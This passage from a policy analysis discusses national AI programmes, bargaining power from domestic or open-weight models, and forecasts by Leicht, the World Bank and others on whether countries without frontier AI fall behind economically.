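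The politics are also harder than they were for Airbus, which could win support by dividing the work, with wings from Britain, fuselage sections from Germany and final assembly in France. Governments could divide data collection and testing in the same way, but large training runs work best with the chips close together. CERN, the European physics laboratory that the blueprint also mentions, is a better model for training because its members agreed to pay for one main site near Geneva. But CERN does not have to sell anything. A joint AI developer would need governments willing to build in one place, as CERN's members were, and the ability to find customers, as Airbus did. The gigafactories so far have neither.

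### Waste, adoption and bargaining power

Critics argue that national programmes waste public money. Sahdev (2026), in *Why India’s AI mission is funding the wrong half*, asks whether a purchase would happen without a subsidy. He says that companies around the world are already competing to make computing power cheaper, and that the chips India is subsidising will be out of date within a few years. He would spend more on data in Indian languages, which foreign companies have less reason to collect. The idle chips support his case, as does the Mission's budget, which sets aside only 2 per cent for data.

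Critics also worry that national models slow adoption, because they give people a worse tool or make them wait. This seems a greater risk in Europe than in India. Indian companies can use any cloud they like, and most use foreign ones. If the EU's cloud act passes and public bodies apply its top levels widely, some may have to give up American services before equally good European ones exist.

Supporters reply that even a weaker domestic system improves a country's bargaining position. Suppose a government values an American model at $100 million a year and a domestic one at $70 million after running costs. The American developer can then charge at most $30 million, because above that price the government would do better with the domestic model. Without a domestic model, the developer could charge up to $100 million, so having one saves the government up to $70 million a year before development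 costs, even if nobody uses it.

An open-weight model from China could do the same for much less. If the government could run Kimi K3 on its own chips and valued that at $65 million, the domestic model would lower the American price by only another $5 million. Most of the bargaining power would come from having the chips and engineers to run any model, rather than from having trained one. Sarvam's decision to sell Chinese models alongside its own fits this reasoning. India's planned change to subsidise running models as well as training them also seems sensible for the same reason.

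A domestic model is more useful where foreign ones serve people badly or where data is secret. CNAS cites Apertus, which Switzerland trained from scratch. Apertus is well behind the frontier, but the canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents. The adapted version does this better than one of Meta's Llama models. Domestic models would also become more valuable if Chinese developers stopped publishing their own.

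There is little evidence yet that domestic models have helped any country get better terms. India escaped the American licence requirements of November 2026, but Krishnan says this was because the United States trusts India, and does not mention Indian models. India had also said it intended to buy $500 billion of American energy, aircraft, technology and other goods over five years.

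## Whether countries without frontier AI fall further behind

India, the EU and nearly every other country will probably keep using frontier AI from American and Chinese companies. In a 2026 forecast, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, warns that countries without frontier AI could lose their place in the world economy for good. The World Bank is more optimistic in its forecast from the same year, arguing that poorer countries can gain a great deal from AI they did not build. But both Leicht and the World Bank expect the leading countries to gain the most.

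### Leicht's permanent periphery

Leicht's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* starts from a worry common in San Francisco, that AI will leave most Americans in a permanent underclass. He thinks Americans have protections that foreigners lack, because they elect the government that regulates and can tax the developers. People in the 193 countries without a frontier developer have no government with these powers.

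He first argues that American officials and developers have three reasons to keep the best models from foreigners. They fear misuse, they fear that rivals will train models on their models' answers, and they may not have enough computing power for everyone. If they did withhold the models, foreign customers would get each new one late. The leaders would pull further ahead, because they can spend their revenue on more chips, learn from their users' data and use good models to build better ones.

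Getting a model late matters most where AI systems compete directly. Leicht's examples are cyberattacks, financial trading and services sold at scale. The profits would add to the American tax base, so other governments would have less money to compensate workers who lose their jobs.

Leicht expects these countries to keep growing, but their exports, such as Japanese machines and Milanese suits, would buy a shrinking share of the world's output, and their governments would lose influence. This resembles Prebisch's forecast for exporters of raw materials, except that the losers include rich manufacturing countries.

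| Part of the argument | What has happened | What Leicht assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted access | American organisations had Mythos Preview about two months before foreign ones, and the June cut-off lasted 18 days | Delays of at least this length will recur |
| A lead that feeds itself | The American share of new computing power has risen | The gap between models will widen too |
| Direct competition | Attackers and defenders already use AI against each other | Such contests will decide a large part of the economy |
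| The tax base | Nearly all frontier developers are American or Chinese | Their profits will be very large |

Leicht openly assumes rapid AI progress and American dominance, and says it is not yet clear how much of their advantage the best models will keep.

The assumption that a lead in AI reinforces itself is the most doubtful of these. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, a forecast on the website LessWrong, argues that if the best AI also improves AI fastest, the leader's advantage can only grow. But followers can copy methods and train on the outputs of the leader's models, and even an excellent automated researcher needs chips for its experiments. The gap between open and closed models has stayed at a few months with no clear trend, although American computing power has grown faster than everyone else's. Leicht also thought that Chinese companies were giving up on open models,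 but Moonshot published the best one yet in November.

The tax argument is stronger, though governments can tax what their residents spend on foreign AI, as many already do with other digital services. But local customers pay much of that tax, so it is a poor substitute for taxing the developers' profits. If competition keeps prices low, there will be less profit for any country to tax, and users will get more of the gain.

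### Leicht's warning against self-sufficiency

Leicht thinks trying to build its own AI is the most likely way for a country to end up on the periphery. If a government makes its companies buy a weaker domestic model, their costs rise and they lose customers to foreign competitors. They then ask for protection as well, and the government has to protect more and more of the economy. Reopening the economy becomes harder each year because the rest of the world keeps moving ahead.

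Leicht contrasts Latin American countries, whose protectionism failed in the 1970s, with South Korea and Taiwan, which protected young industries for a time and then entered world markets. The two Asian economies grew faster than the rest of the world while they caught up. He doubts that ageing European countries could do the same. His warning applies more to the EU's proposed cloud law than to India's programme, which doesn't restrict foreign AI.

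Leicht advises countries to bargain for access. They can offer American developers land, electricity and money for data centres in return for access to the models that run there. They can also specialise in things an AI-driven economy will still need, such as chipmaking machines, precision manufacturing and drug production. Leicht argues that the United States would find it hard to break such a deal, because it would lose computing power that somebody had already paid for. The UAE's experience gives some reason to doubt this, because it made a similar deal and its main AI company still has chip permissions that expire in April 2027.

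Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. The World Bank largely shares this view.

The June cut-off made Leicht less sure that bargaining will always work. In *The Moonshot*, written days later, Leicht (2026) still prefers access deals but says a joint frontier project by allied democracies "might yet become the only play". The EU, Canada and Australia would start the project, and Britain, Japan and South Korea could join later. In an interview with Tom Reed, he put the cost at about $500 billion over four years. That is $125 billion a year, less than Alphabet alone expects to invest in 2026. Leicht worries more about politics than cost, because the United States could offer any member a better deal to leave.

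### The World Bank's advice: adopt, adapt, advance

The World Bank's 2026 World Development Report, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, describes three ways that low- and middle-income countries, home to 6.8 billion people, can benefit from AI. They can adopt existing tools, adapt them to their own languages, laws and conditions, or advance the technology by building frontier models. The World Bank advises nearly all developing countries to concentrate on the first two, because only a handful of countries can afford the third.

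The case for optimism is that AI can do work for which poor countries have too few trained people. In Ghana, a mathematics tutor called Rori works by text message on basic phones. Pupils who used it for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months gained nearly an extra year of learning, at about $5 per pupil. In Bangladesh, AI that reads medical images raised the number of patients screened each day for an eye complication of diabetes by nearly 40 per cent. Neither service needs the newest model, so getting new models two months late would hardly matter to users.

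Adapting imported tools matters because they can give bad advice. In Nigeria, a medical tool trained on data from rich countries recommended far too many laboratory tests. Users also need the skill to judge that advice. An AI business adviser in Kenya helped small businesses that were already doing well but lowered the performance of weaker ones, whose owners more often followed generic advice that didn't suit their businesses.

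Successful pilots are weak evidence of how AI will affect whole countries. The World Bank found that only 0.2 per cent of articles on AI in health care measured its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. It also says there is little definitive evidence of AI speeding up growth or creating jobs on a large scale. Many places also lack the basics. In sub-Saharan Africa, 32 per cent of rural schools have no regular electricity, 68 per cent have no consistent internet access, and 89 per cent of ten-year-olds cannot read a simple text.

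The World Bank shares some of Leicht's concern about dependence. It says that the share of notable new models that are open has declined since 2020, and that running open models for millions of people usually requires foreign cloud services and chips.

Like Leicht, the World Bank warns against building everything at home. AI gets cheaper when suppliers can serve the whole world, so each country that makes its own version loses some of that saving and leaves a smaller market for the others. The World Bank thinks this could become a "development trap", in which governments spend money they need for health and education and still depend on imported chips. It recommends using several suppliers for each layer, running open models on computers shared within a region, and bargaining jointly with other countries. It accepts that some chokepoints will remain.

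### Jobs at risk and jobs that could gain

Rich countries have more jobs that AI could take over. The World Bank (2026) gives these figures in its press release:

| Share of existing jobs | Low- and middle-income countries | High-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| At risk of automation | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| Likely to become more productive | 16.2% | 18.7% |

Developing countries have 3.6 jobs that could become more productive with AI for each job at risk from it, while rich countries have only 1.3. But the share of jobs at risk is low in poor countries mainly because fewer people there work in offices. About four-fifths of jobs in poor countries are in neither group, so AI in its present form offers those workers little direct help with their tasks.

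The figures build on work by the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency. ILO researchers began with Polish data that list 29,753 tasks by occupation. They asked 1,640 workers to what extent AI could do tasks from a sample of 2,861, had experts review the answers, and trained a model to score the other tasks. This gave scores for 436 occupations. If AI can do most of an occupation's tasks, the World Bank treats jobs in that occupation as open to automation. If AI can do some tasks but not others, the Bank expects the workers to become more productive. It then counts how many people in each country have each kind of job.

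These scores measure what AI could do, which may be very different from how employers use it. They are also based on each occupation's present tasks, which may change, and they cannot include occupations that don't exist yet. If robots become able to do more manual work, many farm and factory jobs would be exposed too. In the World Bank's scenario for such advances, the exposed share of jobs in developing countries rises above 50 per cent by 2035.

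A small share of jobs can still be very important. In Kenya, finance, information technology and other knowledge-intensive services provided 2 per cent of jobs but 19 per cent of growth between 2006 and 2019. Outsourced office work employs about 1.3 million people in the Philippines. In South Asia, monthly listings for the white-collar occupations that AI can most easily replace have fallen by about 20 per cent. One large freelance platform reported that jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39 per cent in 2025, although other studies of outsourcing found no effect or an increase. If outsourcing shrinks, poorer countries could lose the route India took to build its software industry.

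### National exposure and use

In *The Jagged Global Economy*, Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) used the ILO's scores to calculate a single measure of exposure for each of 141 countries. They multiplied each occupation's score by its share of the country's workers and added up the results. If half of a country's workers had jobs with a score of 0.5 and the other half had jobs with a score of 0.1, its exposure would be 0.3.

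Luxembourg, with its large financial sector, had the highest exposure at 0.37, and Burundi, where most people farm, had the lowest at 0.14. Office and knowledge workers make up 61 per cent of employment in the United States, 14 per cent in India and 5 per cent in Mozambique, and this share explains most of the differences in exposure between countries. The results exclude China, Canada and Saudi Arabia for lack of data, and assume that an occupation involves the same tasks in every country.

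More exposed countries use AI more. An increase of 0.1 in exposure goes with 12 times as much use of Claude per working-age person and, by Microsoft's measure, about 20 percentage points more people using AI tools. But Murugan and colleagues also found that knowing a country's exposure barely improves predictions of its AI use if one already knows its income and share of office workers. The link between exposure and use therefore mostly reflects the fact that rich countries with many office workers use more AI.

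AI can also affect a country through its citizens who work abroad. Jobs in Tajikistan are less exposed to AI than jobs in about four-fifths of countries. But remittances equal 48 per cent of Tajikistan's GDP, and most of them come from Russia, where jobs are much more exposed. When remittances are included, Tajikistan's exposure is higher than that of three-quarters of countries. If AI lowers wages in Moscow, families in Tajikistan will lose income whether or not anyone there uses AI. This is dependency in Cardoso's sense, and the Tajik government has almost no influence over it.

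AI has reached poorer countries unusually quickly. According to the World Bank, these countries began using steam engines widely about 80 years after rich countries did. The delay was about 40 years for electricity and 20 for computers and the internet. ChatGPT took six months to get half of its traffic from middle-income countries.

ChatGPT use is still very uneven across countries. By April 2025, nearly 25 per cent of internet users in high-income countries had adopted it, compared with 5.8 per cent in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7 per cent in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7 per cent in low-income countries. An internet user in a high-income country was about 36 times as likely to use it as one in a low-income country, though jobs in high-income countries are only about three times as exposed to AI. These estimates understate use in China and may count some people in high-income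 countries twice, but these errors are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

Businesses differ less. The World Bank surveyed more than 4,200 firms in 2026 and compared the United States with the average of India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand:

| Share of firms using AI chatbots | Six developing countries | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 5–19 workers | 17% | 24% |
| 20 or more workers | 27% | 51% |

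Adoption in Kenya and Nigeria was close to the American level. The gap was wider for advanced uses. In the six countries, 10 per cent of firms were using AI agents or automating processes, compared with 24 per cent in the United States. The survey covered only registered firms with at least five workers. More than half of workers in low-income and lower-middle-income countries work for themselves, so the typical business there probably uses much less AI than these figures suggest.

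### Slower catching up

The World Bank estimates AI's effect on an economy by multiplying how much AI saves on a task by the share of the economy it applies to. Suppose AI can help with tasks that make up 20 per cent of GDP, firms use it for a quarter of those tasks, and it cuts costs by 15 per cent where they use it. Productivity then rises by 0.75 per cent (0.20 × 0.25 × 0.15). If firms used it for half of those tasks, the gain would double even if the model did not improve.

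By this method, the gains in advanced economies are more than twice those in developing ones. About two-thirds of the difference comes from lower use of AI in developing countries and one-third from their mix of jobs. Potential growth is the rate an economy can sustain when it makes full use of its workers and machines. In the most optimistic scenario, AI raises potential growth in the 2020s from 1.2 to 3.6 per cent a year in advanced economies, and from 4.1 to 4.9 per cent in developing ones. In the least optimistic scenario, it is only 1.3 per cent in advanced economies.

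Developing countries would be richer with AI than without it and would still grow faster than advanced economies, but they would catch up much more slowly. Their combined output would take about 56 years to double relative to that of advanced economies at the optimistic rates with AI, compared with about 25 years at the rates without it. Catching up in income per person would take longer still, because developing countries' populations are growing faster.

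*The Global Impact of AI* (2025), a study by economists at the International Monetary Fund, similarly found that AI could boost growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income countries. The study's model combines how exposed a country's industries are to AI, how well prepared the country is to use it, and the country's access to data and technology. Better preparation and access would narrow the gap but were unlikely to close it.

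The World Bank thinks AI will very probably increase inequality between countries. In its main scenario, the gap between rich and developing countries in the share of people using AI grows from 24 percentage points in 2025 to 46 in 2035. The gap could shrink only if use grew much faster in developing countries, which the World Bank thinks is unlikely. The World Bank is hopeful about what governments could achieve, but its central forecast is fairly close to Leicht's.

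### Inventing a technology and spreading it

The strongest historical support for the World Bank's advice comes from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries rise more by spreading a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, through many industries than by inventing it first or dominating the newest industry.

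Germany led the world in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economy. Many historians have seen new industries like chemistry as the key to economic power. Ding instead credits the United States' training of large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers, who brought machine tools and interchangeable parts into one industry after another. Japan never overtook the United States, even though it dominated consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s and many Americans expected it to pull ahead. Ding points out that the United States spread computing more widely through its economy.

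Ding's history is evidence against Leicht's assumption that a country must have the very best technology to prosper. It gives poor countries less reason for optimism, because the countries that prospered had many engineers and Burundi does not. Ding also compared great powers, which could make most of the technology themselves. The history applies better to downloaded models than to rented ones, because a foreign government can cut off access to a rented model, whereas a factory owner in 1900 kept his machine tools whatever foreign governments did.

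### Speed and the gap between models

*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Alasdair Phillips-Robins, Teddy Tawil and Sam Winter-Levy, 2026) shows that the disagreement depends on how fast the best AI improves and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open or cheap alternatives. It combines these two factors into four possible futures: Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

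Chokepoint World, the future Leicht fears, combines fast progress with a large gap. Huge amounts of computing power bring dramatic improvements, developers learn to stop others from copying their models, and the United States keeps the best ones for itself and a few favoured customers. The World Bank's advice works best when the gap is small, because a country can then get nearly everything it needs from several suppliers. Even then, the country's companies have to reorganise quickly if progress is fast.

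If AI progress depends on enormous computing power, faster progress will also tend to widen the gap between the leader and other countries. It also makes the same delay matter more. Suppose the length of task AI can handle doubles every D months. A country whose models are L months behind can then handle tasks 2^(−L/D) times as long as the leader's.

| Doubling time | Two months behind | Four months behind | Eight months behind |
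|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 89% | 79% | 63% |
| 6 months | 79% | 63% | 40% |
| 3 months | 63% | 40% | 16% |

If the leader's model can handle a ten-hour task, a model four months behind can handle a task of about eight hours if progress is slow, but only four hours if it is fast. Someone who needs only two-hour tasks done would hardly notice the difference.

The effect on national income is smaller. In the World Bank's most optimistic scenario, AI adds 2.4 percentage points a year to growth in advanced economies. Getting the same benefits four months later would leave a country's output about 0.8 per cent lower (2.4 × 4 ÷ 12). If AI added 24 points a year, the loss would be about 7 per cent.

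In both cases the loss stays at the same percentage each year, so a fixed delay doesn't by itself make a country fall further behind. Leicht writes that the effects of a permanent two-month lag could quickly compound. That would require progress to keep accelerating, the lag to lengthen, or companies to be unable to win back customers they lost during the delay. The last condition seems plausible in finance and software, but much less so in farming or health care.

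Open models currently trail the best models by a few months, but for most countries this lag does less harm than low use of AI. A country that applies AI to a tenth as many tasks as the United States gets about a tenth of the benefit, even with the same model. The lag would matter more if open releases stopped, or if the best models became so much better that older ones could no longer compete.

Governments don't know which future they will face, so Winter-Levy and his co-authors look for policies that would help in several. They think controlling a chokepoint in the AI supply chain would be useful in almost every future and most useful in the worst one, but a low-income country has little chance of acquiring one. Its safest investments are electricity, internet access and schools, which would raise incomes even if AI disappoints.
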